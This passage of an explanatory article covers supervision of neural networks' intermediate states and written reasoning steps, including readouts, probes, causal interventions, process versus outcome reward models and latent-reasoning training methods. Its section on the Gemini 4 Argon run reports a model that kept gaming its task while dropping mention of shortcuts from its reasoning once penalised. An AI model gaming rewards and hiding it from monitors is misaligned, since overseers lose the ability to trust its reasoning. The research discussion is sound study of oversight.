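# Supervising a Neural Network's Internal Steps: Effects on Generalisation, Faithfulness and Mechanism

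## What does it mean to supervise a network's internal dynamics?

Intermediate-state supervision trains a neural network with a signal that covers both its answer and the states it passes through to reach that answer. Most training scores only the answer. Proponents hope the extra signal will help the network handle problems unlike those it trained on, and make its internal states an accurate account of how it reaches its answers. Researchers have made much the same case for process supervision, which *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines as labelling each step of a model's written reasoning as valid or not. Internal states are harder to supervise than written steps because they are long lists of numbers that a person can't simply read, so extra tools are needed.

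### One step, repeated

The list of numbers a network holds at a given layer, position or time step is a *hidden state*, written h. A *transition rule* F takes one hidden state, with any new input x, to the next:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t+1))

After the last step, T, a final function turns h(T) into an answer. The sequence h(0), h(1), ..., h(T) for one input is the network's *trajectory*.

The equation literally describes a recurrent network, which takes in a sequence one item at a time. It also fits the looped transformers that Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) studied in *Beyond the Training Horizon*. A transformer is the architecture behind today's language models, and a looped one runs the same stack of layers repeatedly, so t counts passes through the stack. *ControlJEPA* (2026) describes ordinary language models with the same equation, where t counts positions in the text and x(t+1) is the next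 word or word fragment. The equation fits these models less closely because a transformer's attention uses stored activations from every earlier position, so h(t) has to stand for that whole store.

### A small example

Start with the number 4 and a list of multipliers: 3, 7, 5. At each step, multiply the current number by the next multiplier, add 1, and keep the remainder after dividing by M, here 10:

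s(k) = (s(k−1) × x(k) + 1) mod M

| Step k | Multiplier x(k) | Working | State s(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | start | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 × 7 + 1 = 22 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 × 5 + 1 = 11 | 1 |

The answer is 1. The states 4, 3, 2, 1 form the *reference trajectory*, the sequence the network should follow. Cabannes and colleagues introduced this kind of task in 2024, and *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) uses it with M = 50. In other settings, the reference comes from a written solution, another network or recordings of brain activity.

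Researchers like such tasks because they know every intermediate state exactly and can check the network against it. Most of the direct evidence on intermediate-state supervision comes from small networks on these tasks. Liang and colleagues' main models, for instance, have three transformer blocks. Nobody has a comparable list of correct intermediate states for drafting a contract or diagnosing a patient, which limits how widely the results apply.

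### Two losses

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. Under outcome-only training it depends on the final answer and nothing else:

L_answer = −log p(y | x)

Here y is the correct answer and p(y | x) is the probability the network assigns to it. The loss is about 0.1 if the network assigns the answer 1 a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it assigns a probability of 0.1. The training example gives the start 4, the multipliers 3, 7 and 5, and the target 1, but not the intermediate values, which are 3 and 2.

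Outcome-only training still changes the hidden states, since the whole network adjusts to lower the loss. But it changes them only in ways that affect the answer. *ControlJEPA* makes this point about the usual next-word loss, which places no explicit constraint on the shape of the trajectory. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, make it about latent reasoning, where a model carries out its steps in hidden states in place of written text. Optimising for the answer, they note, gives no direct guarantee that those states correspond to meaningful steps. (They use "process supervision" for hidden states too. Keeping that name for written steps avoids a lot of confusion.)

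Intermediate-state supervision adds a second term:

L = L_answer + λ Σ D(R(h(t)), s(t)), summed over steps t = 1 to T

R is a *readout*, a small function that translates a hidden state into a named quantity, in this case a number from 0 to 9. D measures the distance between that number and the reference state s(t). The weight λ sets how much the intermediate states matter compared with the answer, and λ = 0 gives outcome-only training. *ORION* (Gokul and Meher, 2026) uses a loss of this form, with a small two-layer network as the readout, but averages over steps and layers where the formula above has a sum. Methods differ a good deal in their choice of R, D and targets.

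The formula also assumes that step t of the network corresponds to step t of the task. But Liang and colleagues point out that one pass through a looped transformer updates every position at once and may not match one step of the task, so whoever writes the loss has to decide which hidden state should hold which number.

To see what the second term adds, suppose D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and a network's readouts are 3, 8, 1 when the correct values are 3, 2, 1. The middle value is wrong, but the answer is still right because 8 × 5 + 1 = 41, which leaves a remainder of 1. Outcome-only training gives this network the same loss as one with all three values correct, while the combined loss is higher by λ for the network with the error.

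The slip is harmless here because multiplying by 5 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 10 preserves only whether a number is odd or even. With the multipliers 3, 7, 5, every even start ends at 1 and every odd start ends at 6. A network could get all of these problems right by tracking only odd and even. That is a *shortcut*, a way to the right answer that skips the intended intermediate steps. Liang and colleagues give the general condition: a network doesn't need to tell two states apart if the remaining steps send both to the same final answer. With a prime M and no multiplier equal to zero, two different states never merge, so this particular shortcut disappears.

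### Accuracy, agreement and causal use

Three different hopes travel together under the claim that intermediate-state supervision "works".

One is accuracy, both on familiar problems and, more interestingly, on an *out-of-distribution test*, which uses inputs unlike the training inputs. Usually that means longer inputs or more steps. Gokul and Meher train on programs of one to four operations, such as folding a sheet of paper, and test on programs of five to eight. They also test on larger sheets, because a network that handles more steps may still fail on larger inputs.

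Another is agreement with the reference. A quantity is *decodable* if a readout can recover it from a hidden state, whether or not the network uses it. If a readout gives 3, 2, 1 on the running example, the trajectory agrees with the reference according to that readout. The readout may come from training, or a researcher may fit one to the finished network, in which case it is usually called a probe.

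A network can be accurate without its internal states closely matching the reference states. On the multiplication task with M = 50, Liang and colleagues found that looped transformers trained on answers alone gave right answers on inputs longer than any in training, although the early reference states were only weakly recoverable.

The remaining hope is *causal use*, which means that changing a state changes the later computation as it would in the intended procedure. Researchers can check this with an *intervention*, in which they replace a hidden state in the middle of a run. In the example, a researcher could pause after step 2, find the part of the hidden state that encodes the 2, and overwrite it with the matching part from a run whose second state was 7. The intended procedure would then compute 7 × 5 + 1 = 36, so the answer should change from 1 to 6. If it stays at 1, the answer does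 not depend on that part in the intended way.

Replacing the 2 with an 8 would be useless, because the prediction is 1 either way. An unchanged answer is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a redundant copy or an alternative pathway can preserve the behaviour when a researcher removes information that the network normally uses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give this warning in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying network internals.

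Faithfulness is the degree to which a network's intermediate states are the ones that produce its answer, so it requires the network to use those states causally. It is even harder to determine whether a faithful network also runs the same mechanism as its reference.

### Why agreement does not imply causal use

The combined loss rewards correct answers and correct readouts, but it doesn't require the answer to depend on what the readout recovers.

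Suppose the hidden state has two parts, a and b. Part a holds the full number at each step (4, 3, 2, 1), while part b holds only whether the number is odd or even. The readout uses a, but the network computes its answer from b, answering 1 if the number before the last step is even and 6 if it is odd. If every training problem ends with the multiplier 5, both terms of the combined loss can go to zero. Now change the last multiplier to 3. Part a correctly moves from 2 to 7, but the network still answers 1 because 2 is even. An overseer inspecting the readouts would see that every step was correct even though the answer was wrong.

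An intervention can show that this network does not follow the intended procedure, but only if it targets the right part of the hidden state. Overwriting a alone leaves the answer to the original problem at 1, whereas the intended procedure would give 6. Swapping the entire hidden state also replaces b, so the answer changes to 6 and the network appears to follow the procedure.

Agreement without use can also arise in a cruder way. A hidden state might store only the inputs 4, 3 and 7, and a readout with enough capacity could then compute (4 × 3 + 1) × 7 + 1 = 92 itself and output a 2 that the network never computed. This is a familiar worry about probes. Barez and colleagues recommend keeping probes as simple as possible and comparing their accuracy with what they achieve on random labels.

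A state in a real network can also be decodable without affecting the output, or affect the output while being hard to decode. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, took an image model that counts squares and rectangles and copied activations from its run on one image into its run on another. In the final layers, a simple readout recovered the count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches' activations left the model's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the readout did poorly, but copying a single object's activations could change the answer from 1 to 2.

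Liang and colleagues found that a looped transformer can retain information in a form that its transition rule can no longer use to compute the next step. The network follows chains of relations between entities, and it could build on an intermediate entity shortly after computing it. After further passes, a readout still recovered that entity 96.9% of the time, but the score for the next step had fallen from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding one fixed direction to the later state raised the score to 0.698.

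The same problem occurs in a much larger model. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a readout for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a nine-billion-parameter language model. They split the model's activations into thousands of components. Of the 100 components that aligned best with the readout, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. That overlap is well above chance, so the readout has some relation to how the model answers. Removing components that were on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for components that mattered only to the readout.

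None of these networks was trained on a loss that tied its intermediate states to a reference, so they show that the gap exists but not whether supervision closes it. It might, because the combined loss trains the readout and the network together, which changes the hidden states. Probes are trained separately from the network, which never adjusts to them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) names this as a main limitation of probes. If a network has to hold the number 2 at step 2 anyway, using it may be the easiest way to reach the answer, but the network may also keep the shortcut and carry the 2 alongside it. The loss allows both, and only experiments can show which one training tends to produce.

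### Why overseers care

The questions are whether training a network on intermediate states makes it generalise better, and whether it makes the network use those states to produce its answers. The two are closely linked for anyone responsible for a deployed system. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes safety evaluation as an inference from performance on a test to behaviour under conditions the test did not include. That inference is only as strong as the reason for expecting the system to behave similarly in the new conditions.

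A right answer provides very little of that reason if we don't know how the network reached it. The odd-and-even network passes every test that ends in a 5. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) points out the same problem in sorting, where a network can output a correctly sorted list without running the algorithm that supplied its training signal. An overseer who knew what procedure the network was following could predict where it fails. A readout that matches the reference but plays no part in producing the answer is arguably worse than no readout, because it encourages overseers to trust a procedure the network is not following.

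Overseers of language models have so far relied on written reasoning, which they can read even if it is incomplete. Future models may put less of their reasoning in writing. In September 2026 *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, another name for the looped design described above. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains the worry that such a model can do more of its work before it has to write anything down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the report and replied that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would leave much of the reasoning in text. According to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026), Pachocki also said that OpenAI is committed to keeping that text interpretable. If later models reason mostly in hidden states, overseers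 will need readouts of those states and will need to know that the answers depend on what the readouts show.

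## Does supervising written reasoning steps work better than supervising answers?

Step supervision usually makes a model's written reasoning sounder, but it does not always produce more correct answers. The two best-known comparisons, from 2022 and 2023, both used mathematics problems and models far weaker than today's. Their designs still matter because the hope that supervising hidden states will improve generalisation and faithfulness relies on their results.

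### Two experiments on mathematics problems

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind ran the first full comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of test problems the model gets wrong, and reasoning error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step. In one example, the model correctly worked out that someone uses 6 face masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and still reached the right total of 12 for two days.

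The outcome-only method showed the model five worked examples, sampled 96 solutions to each training problem, kept the ones that reached the right answer, trained on those, and repeated. It did not check the steps. The alternative trained the model on the written solutions included in the dataset.

They also trained separate models, called reward models, to score solutions. An outcome reward model learns to predict, after each step, whether the solution will end in the right answer. A step-level reward model (usually called a process reward model) learns to predict whether every step so far is correct, so it needs step labels. Human annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's attempt, and marked the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The final training set had 9,856 step labels on 1,560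 solutions.

To use a reward model at test time, the researchers sampled 96 solutions per problem and added up the scores of solutions with the same final answer. They chose the answer with the highest total and output its highest-scoring solution. Without a reward model, they chose the most common answer.

| Trained on | Solution chosen by | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
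| Answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Step-level reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on written solutions barely changed the final-answer error but substantially reduced the reasoning error. The step-level reward model hardly beat the outcome-level one. The 0.9-point gap in reasoning error is well within the measurement uncertainty, since the 3.5% figure could be anything from 0.5% to 6.5% depending on how disagreements between raters are treated.

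The gap is small partly because the outcome reward model had apparently learned to check steps anyway. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer-based labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can spot a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer itself. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to right answers.

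They also tried their models on pre-algebra problems from MATH, a harder dataset. All the models got 60–70% of the problems wrong, with no noticeable pattern by type of supervision. So this experiment doesn't support the idea that supervising steps improves generalisation.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reported a much bigger advantage for step labels. The team, at OpenAI, used GPT-4 and the MATH dataset. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and the team trained only on labels up to the first mistake. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, roughly 80 times as many labels as in the earlier experiment. They mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong answer but that the current reward model rated highly. In a smaller test, they estimated that this selection makes labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

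Their step-level reward model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each step being correct. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60, and lowering one of them to 0.2 reduces the score to 0.13. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,860 sampled solutions for each problem solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and it fell further behind the step-level model as the number of sampled solutions grew.

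The step-level model also did best on new questions from recent American school exams and mathematics competitions, solving 72.9% of them, against 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for a majority vote. On the calculus, chemistry and physics exams, the outcome model did worse than the vote. These results are evidence of generalisation, though the shift from mathematics problems to other mathematics and science problems is fairly modest.

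### Which outcome baseline?

The large-scale comparison wasn't like for like. The outcome reward model trained on a different set of solutions, about ten times larger. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a cleaner version with much smaller models. All the reward models in it trained on identical solutions, and the large step-level reward model stood in for the human labellers. The small models got one of three kinds of label:

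- a judgement of each step by the large model
- a single judgement of the whole solution by the large model
- a check of the final answer against the answer key

At every dataset size, training on step labels worked better than training on judgements of whole solutions or on checks against the answer key. Whole-solution judgements also worked better than answer-key checks, because those checks count a solution as correct even when it reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

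The choice of baseline therefore changes what the result means. Step labels locate the mistake, which neither baseline does. They also catch correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, which the whole-solution judgement catches too but the answer key misses. Lightman and colleagues prefer the whole-solution baseline because they think such lucky answers are probably a bigger problem in MATH than elsewhere, but they invite readers to decide for themselves. For someone choosing between outcome-only training and step labels, the answer key seems the fairer comparison, since outcome-only training normally uses it. The whole-solution judgement came from a model trained on 800,000 step labels, so it indirectly includes step supervision.

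Lightman and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier experiment to scale. In their data, a small amount of step supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and step supervision performs better as labels are added. This explanation is plausible, but the two projects also used different base models and problems of different difficulty.

People who cite their experiment tend to forget that the team never trained the model that writes the solutions on the reward model's scores. All of the improvement comes from choosing better among finished solutions. The team also graded the chosen solutions only by final answer, so the main result doesn't measure how often the reasoning was sound.

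### Is feedback on answers enough in principle?

The usual argument for step labels is that a wrong answer doesn't show which step was wrong. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that under certain conditions this problem matters less than people assumed.

In their setting, a solution has H steps. At each step the learner is in a state s, takes an action a, and earns a reward r(s, a). Step feedback gives the learner every reward, while outcome feedback gives it only the total. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The learner has a fixed set of n solutions produced by one policy and must estimate how well a different policy would do.

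That is only possible if the data include the kinds of things the new policy would do. *Coverage* measures this, and there are two ways to define it:

C_step = the largest value of d_new(s, a) / d_data(s, a), over all steps and all pairs (s, a)

C_path = the largest value of d_new(τ) / d_data(τ), over all complete solutions τ

Here d is the probability that a policy reaches a given pair or produces a given solution. A low ratio means good coverage. Suppose there are ten steps with two options each, and the state records only the step number. The old policy chooses at random, and the new one always takes the first option. The new policy takes each first option twice as often as the old one, so C_step is 2. But the old policy produces the sequence of ten first options only once in 1,024 attempts, so C_path is 1,024.

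Outcome feedback scores complete solutions, so one would expect it to need good coverage of complete solutions. Jia and colleagues show that C_step is enough. Their method takes half of the data and fits a reward function whose step rewards add up, as nearly as possible, to the observed totals. It then uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half, and hands the result to any algorithm that expects step feedback. The hard part of the proof is a lemma that bounds the error on complete solutions using only the step-level ratio. Up to a constant, the error in the estimated value of the new policy is at most

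H^(3/2) × √( C_step × log(K/δ) / n )

where K is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails.

The paper describes outcome feedback as no harder statistically than step feedback "up to polynomial factors in horizon", the number of steps. Those factors can be large. With the same coverage, a tenfold increase in steps can require 1,000 times as much data to guarantee the same error. The theorem covers only the number of samples needed. It assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the learner can find the best fit, which may not happen in real training.

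It doesn't guarantee correct rewards for individual steps either. If the fitted function subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every first step and adds 0.1 to the reward for every second step, the totals stay the same. The same policy still looks best, but the step rewards would mislead someone checking which steps were sound. If the true reward depends only on the final answer, the mask solution with two days in a day gets the full reward.

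The coverage condition is the biggest problem for language models. In the ten-step example, the state did not include the earlier choices. In written reasoning, the state is normally all of the text so far, so no two solutions share a last step. C_step is then as large as C_path, which is 1,024 in the example and would be about 10^15 with 50 steps.

*The Critical Horizon* gives this exponential growth as the reason its own setting falls outside the theorem. It proves a bound in the opposite direction. If each later step preserves only a fraction η of the evidence about an earlier one, the evidence that the outcome carries about step t shrinks in proportion to η^(H−t). Past some distance from the end, a learner needs exponentially many outcomes to tell whether a step was good. The paper's worked examples match the formula

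critical horizon ≈ ln(n × Δ²) / ln(1/η)

where Δ² is the strength of the original signal. With 10,000 observed outcomes, Δ² = 0.2 and η = 0.85, this comes to 47 steps. With η = 0.90 it is 72. More data helps surprisingly little: ten times as many outcomes would add only 14 steps to the 47.

The earlier multiplication example shows how evidence disappears: its final answer is the same whether the state before it was 2 or 8.

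Sampling many continuations from the same point doesn't avoid the limit, because the continuations tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between their outcomes is 0.1, any number of them will provide no more information than ten independent ones.

A weak signal can be harmless, because an early step that barely affects the outcome also barely affects how often the current model succeeds. It becomes a problem when a better model's success would depend on that step, or when an overseer wants to know whether the step itself is valid. Step labels help in both cases. The two results don't contradict each other, and which one applies depends mostly on how well the training solutions cover what a better model would write.

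### Training on checkable answers

Developers have found that outcome rewards can achieve a lot. Jia and colleagues cite the 2025 paper on DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that learned directly from outcomes through reinforcement learning. Outcome rewards are attractive mostly because they cost less. An answer key for GSM8K has one to four tokens (words or word fragments) per problem, while a written solution has hundreds, and paying people to judge every step costs even more.

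Developers still use step-level rewards, but in a cheaper form, with labels derived from outcomes. To label a step, the developer has a model complete the solution many times from that point and counts how often it reaches the right answer. If 9 out of 10 completions succeed, the step has an estimated value of 0.9. Earlier automatic labels were cruder. Uesato and colleagues used a method based on matching intermediate numerical results and got a final-answer error of 15.9%, compared with 14.1% for human labels.

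Jia and colleagues show that it matters how one turns these values into rewards. Take two three-step solutions to a problem that the model solves half the time:

| | Value after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Sum of values | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 (wrong) | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| Solution B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 (right) | 1.5 | +0.5 |

Adding up the values gives A the higher score because it looked promising for longer, even though it got the wrong answer. Adding up the changes from step to step, starting from 0.5, gives B the higher score. The intermediate values cancel, so the total is always the final result minus the starting value. The change in value at each step is called the step's advantage. Jia and colleagues prove that any policy's advantage function can serve as an optimal step-level reward, while raw values can lead to worse policies.

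A label of this kind doesn't mean what a human step label means. It measures the chance of reaching the right answer, so a false step that the model usually recovers from will score well. Developers who use such labels get more precise credit assignment, but they lose much of the protection against bad reasoning that made step supervision attractive in the first place. (Formal proofs are an exception, because a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid.)

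There is no consensus on how much step-level reward models add now. *The Critical Horizon* treats them as necessary for long enough chains of reasoning, and still cites the human-labelled results from 2023 for large gains. Jia and colleagues think any remaining gap between step and outcome supervision probably comes from weak algorithms rather than a lack of information in the outcomes. *The Critical Horizon* also points out that average step scores can easily mislead. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being right, the average score is 0.99, but all 100 steps are right only 37% of the time. Multiplying the step probabilities, as Lightman and colleagues did, avoids this mistake.

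### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Training signals on written steps can also make the steps less honest. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts (gaming the task to get a high score) to the model's written reasoning. The measurements are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

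The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less often.

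The 61% figure measures vocabulary, so it would make the change look better than it was to an overseer who tracked suspicious words. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start, 89 openly discussed and 11 silent, there would be 126 at the end, about 80 open and 46 silent. Open shortcuts would have fallen by only a tenth, while silent ones would have quadrupled.

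This penalty applied to what the reasoning revealed, unlike a label for whether a step in a proof is correct. But Uesato and colleagues had anticipated the underlying problem. They argued that in mathematics bad reasoning usually hurts the answer, so rewarding right answers and rewarding sound steps encourage much the same behaviour. In other domains, bad behaviour can raise the score. If a model is rewarded for taking a shortcut but penalised for mentioning it, it can score highest by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

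### Judging steps and prescribing them

How much of this carries over to hidden states? Less than the shared vocabulary suggests.

Process supervision usually judges steps that the model has proposed, and a judge can accept any valid route. Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions from their labellers to avoid biasing them towards one route. Intermediate-state supervision prescribes the route. In the running example, the reference states after the start are 3, 2 and 1. A network could also expand the calculation into 420 + 35 + 5 + 1 = 461, which leaves the correct remainder of 1. A judge would accept that working, but a loss that ties the hidden states to 3, 2 and 1 would penalise a network whose states hold 420, 455 and 461.

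Prescribing a state gives the network a target, which marking a step as wrong does not. Prescribing also works from the start of training, when a network may not yet produce any steps worth approving. The drawback is that the network has to learn the reference procedure even if another one would suit it better.

The closest written counterpart to training on hidden states is training on worked solutions, which Uesato and colleagues included as one of their process-based methods. It produced most of their improvement in reasoning, with little change in final answers and no visible benefit on harder problems. The better-known result from Lightman and colleagues is a weaker guide because it is about choosing among finished solutions, which training on hidden states doesn't involve.

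Another difference, which matters more for faithfulness, is that when a language model writes "2", the 2 becomes part of the input for everything it writes afterwards. The model may ignore it, and Uesato and colleagues caution that written reasoning doesn't necessarily represent the model's internal reasoning. But a correct written step at least gives the later computation a correct input, and anyone can replace the 2 with a 7 and see whether the answer changes.

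An auxiliary readout's output goes only to the loss function, not back into the network, so editing that output can't change the answer. Training does shape the hidden state, but the answer may not depend on what the readout recovers, as in the odd-and-even network described earlier. Some latent reasoning methods feed the hidden state back in as the next input, so a supervised state is at least part of the computation that leads to the answer.

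## How can hidden states be given targets?

The steps of an algorithm or a written solution are numbers and sentences, but a hidden state is a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries. Nobody knows which vector should represent "2", so every method needs a way to compare hidden states with numbers or sentences. The methods differ mainly in how tightly they constrain the hidden state. One popular technique resembles intermediate-state supervision but is not a form of it.

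### Predicting the algorithm's state

The plainest method is the readout from the combined loss described earlier. Its main test bed is *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022), which covers 30 textbook algorithms for tasks such as sorting and finding shortest paths. Each problem comes with an input, an output and a series of *hints*, which are the algorithm's intermediate states. When insertion sort works on the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, for example, the list goes through these states:

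5 2 4 3 1 → 2 5 4 3 1 → 2 4 5 3 1 → 2 3 4 5 1 → 1 2 3 4 5

Most of the networks are graph neural networks. These keep one vector for each element of the problem (here, each number in the list) and update all the vectors at every step by passing messages between elements. Small decoders then predict the hints from the vectors. In the sorting task, the decoders predict a pointer from each element to the one before it in the current order, rather than a rearranged list. They also predict two markers, which show which element the algorithm is placing and where it goes.

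People design these hints to suit the network. Textbook insertion sort moves an element back one place at a time, but a graph network can compare that element with all the others at once, so Veličković and colleagues leave those moves out. They try to make each set of hints predictable from the previous set in a single round of messages.

The loss depends on the type of hint: squared error for an ordinary number, cross-entropy for a choice between categories or elements. Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, combine them like this:

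L = L_output + average over hints i and steps t of ℓ_i(predicted hint, true hint)

This is the earlier combined loss with an average in place of the sum and λ = 1.

If a readout is used only to compute the loss, researchers can delete it after training without changing how the network runs. But CLRS models normally feed the predicted hints back as inputs to the next step, so their decoders have to stay. That makes a hint a bit like a written step, although the network also carries its vectors forward between steps and doesn't have to rely on the hint.

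### Matching a fixed vector

The remaining methods come from latent reasoning in language models. A language model normally turns each token it writes into an *embedding*, a vector that it takes as its next input. A latent reasoning model uses its last hidden state as the next input instead of writing a token. We call each hidden state that replaces written reasoning a latent step, L_t.

One way to give L_t a target is to pick a vector in advance and penalise the distance to it. Chen and colleagues call this *geometric compression*:

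L_GC = ‖L_t − e_t‖²

Here e_t is the average embedding of the tokens in written step t. The targets come from a written solution and a table of embeddings. There is no readout, so there's nothing to delete afterwards.

The second step of the running example, where the correct state is 2, shows how different this is from a readout. Suppose hidden states have only two entries, and the readout adds them. Suppose also that the written step has just three tokens, 3, 7 and 2, with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 0). Geometric compression uses the average of these embeddings, (1, 1), as the target.

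| Hidden state | Readout | Readout loss (target 2) | Distance loss (target (1, 1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (5, −3) | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The readout loss is zero wherever the two entries add up to 2, while the distance loss is zero at only one point. The distance loss is also lower at (1, 2), which reads out as the wrong number, than at (2, 0), which reads out as the right one.

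The readout usually trains together with the network, so it has more freedom than the table suggests. If the hidden states moved to a different line, the readout could adjust to match and the loss would stay at zero. With cross-entropy over the ten possible digits, the loss is never exactly zero, but it is close to zero across a whole region of states.

The drawback of this freedom is that the network could carry the odd-or-even shortcut in a direction that the readout ignores, such as the one separating (2, 0) from (5, −3). Matching a fixed vector exactly leaves no such direction free, but the network could still use the shortcut, because a transformer's attention can look back at the question and bypass the supervised vector.

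A fixed vector may also be a poor summary of the step. An average ignores order, so 7 − 3 and 3 − 7 would get the same target. Chen and colleagues tested how much information the averages lose by giving a model the exact target vectors and training it to answer from those alone. It solved 41.2% of grade-school word problems, compared with 43.1% for a model that wrote out its own steps. Even hitting the targets perfectly would therefore have been slightly less accurate than writing out the steps.

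### Writing the step back out

*Generative reconstruction* drops the fixed vector. An auxiliary decoder D receives the latent step and tries to write out the corresponding step S_t of the solution:

L_GR = −log D(S_t | L_t)

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, built their method around this loss. The model produces a fixed number of latent steps and then writes its answer. For each latent step, a decoder with the same architecture as the model predicts the matching written step, one token at a time:

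L = λ_step × L_step + λ_lm × L_answer

where L_step adds up −log p(token | L_t, earlier tokens of the step) over every token of every step. The gradient, which tells training how to adjust each weight, runs back through the decoder into the latent step and from there into the model. After training the decoder goes, so answering costs no more than it did without the extra loss. Researchers can also keep a copy to inspect what the latent steps contain.

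This loss is low for any hidden state that the decoder can turn into the right text, which is a much looser condition than matching (1, 1). Like a readout, the decoder adapts to the network during training. But a decoder as large as the model can work out much of the text itself instead of reading it from the hidden state.

Giving the decoder the earlier tokens of the step creates a subtler problem. During training, these are the true tokens, a practice called *teacher forcing*. In the step "3 × 7 + 1 → 2", for example, the decoder has already received "3 × 7 + 1 →" when it predicts the final 2, so it can compute the 2 without the latent step. The loss therefore puts pressure on the hidden state to hold the 3 and the 7, but much less on it to hold the 2, which is the reference state. A readout with the target 2 at least supervises the right quantity.

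*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) offers a way to avoid this problem. It gives each written step a block of hidden states, up to 25 in the larger models, and the model's own output layer must decode each hidden state into one token of the step. A hidden state has no access to the true tokens before it, so the one for the final 2 must itself encode the 2. The method also has no second decoder to train or discard.

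### Replacing written steps in stages

Coconut, the method of Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, gives the latent steps no targets of their own. Training starts with fully written solutions. At stage k, latent steps replace the first k written steps, and the loss covers only the text that is left:

L_stage-k = −Σ log p(S_j | L_1, ..., L_k, S_(k+1), ..., S_(j−1)), summed over the remaining steps j > k and the answer

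With one latent step for each written step, the running example goes through four stages:

| Stage | Latent steps | Text the model must still write |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 × 3 + 1 → 3, then 3 × 7 + 1 → 2, then 2 × 5 + 1 → 1, answer 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 × 7 + 1 → 2, then 2 × 5 + 1 → 1, answer 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 × 5 + 1 → 1, answer 1 |
| 3 | 3 | answer 1 |

Hao and colleagues stress that this objective encourages a latent step to help predict what comes next, not to compress the text it replaces. At stage 2, prediction still requires the full state, because the model has to write "2 × 5" and can't do so if it has kept only "even". Stage 3 is outcome-only training, so the full state is no longer required and the odd-or-even shortcut is again enough to minimise the loss. In their experiments on logic problems, each stage lasted five passes through the data, and the model then stayed in the last stage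 until the fiftieth pass, so anything it learned in the earlier stages had to persist through that training.

The schedule is also slow because each latent step needs the one before it, so a stage with n latent steps takes n + 1 runs of the model for every training example. Hao and colleagues also reset the optimiser at every stage, discarding its running averages of past gradients. Chen and colleagues found this reset important, and suggest that the old averages would otherwise hinder learning at the new latent positions.

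Nothing prevents combining the stages with a target. Chen and colleagues add either of the two previous losses for every latent step introduced so far:

L = L_stage-k + λ Σ L_align(L_t, S_t), summed over t = 1 to k

with λ = 1. In this version the latent steps keep a target in the last stage, when the rest of the loss depends only on the answer.

### Aligning one position, or predicting compressed text

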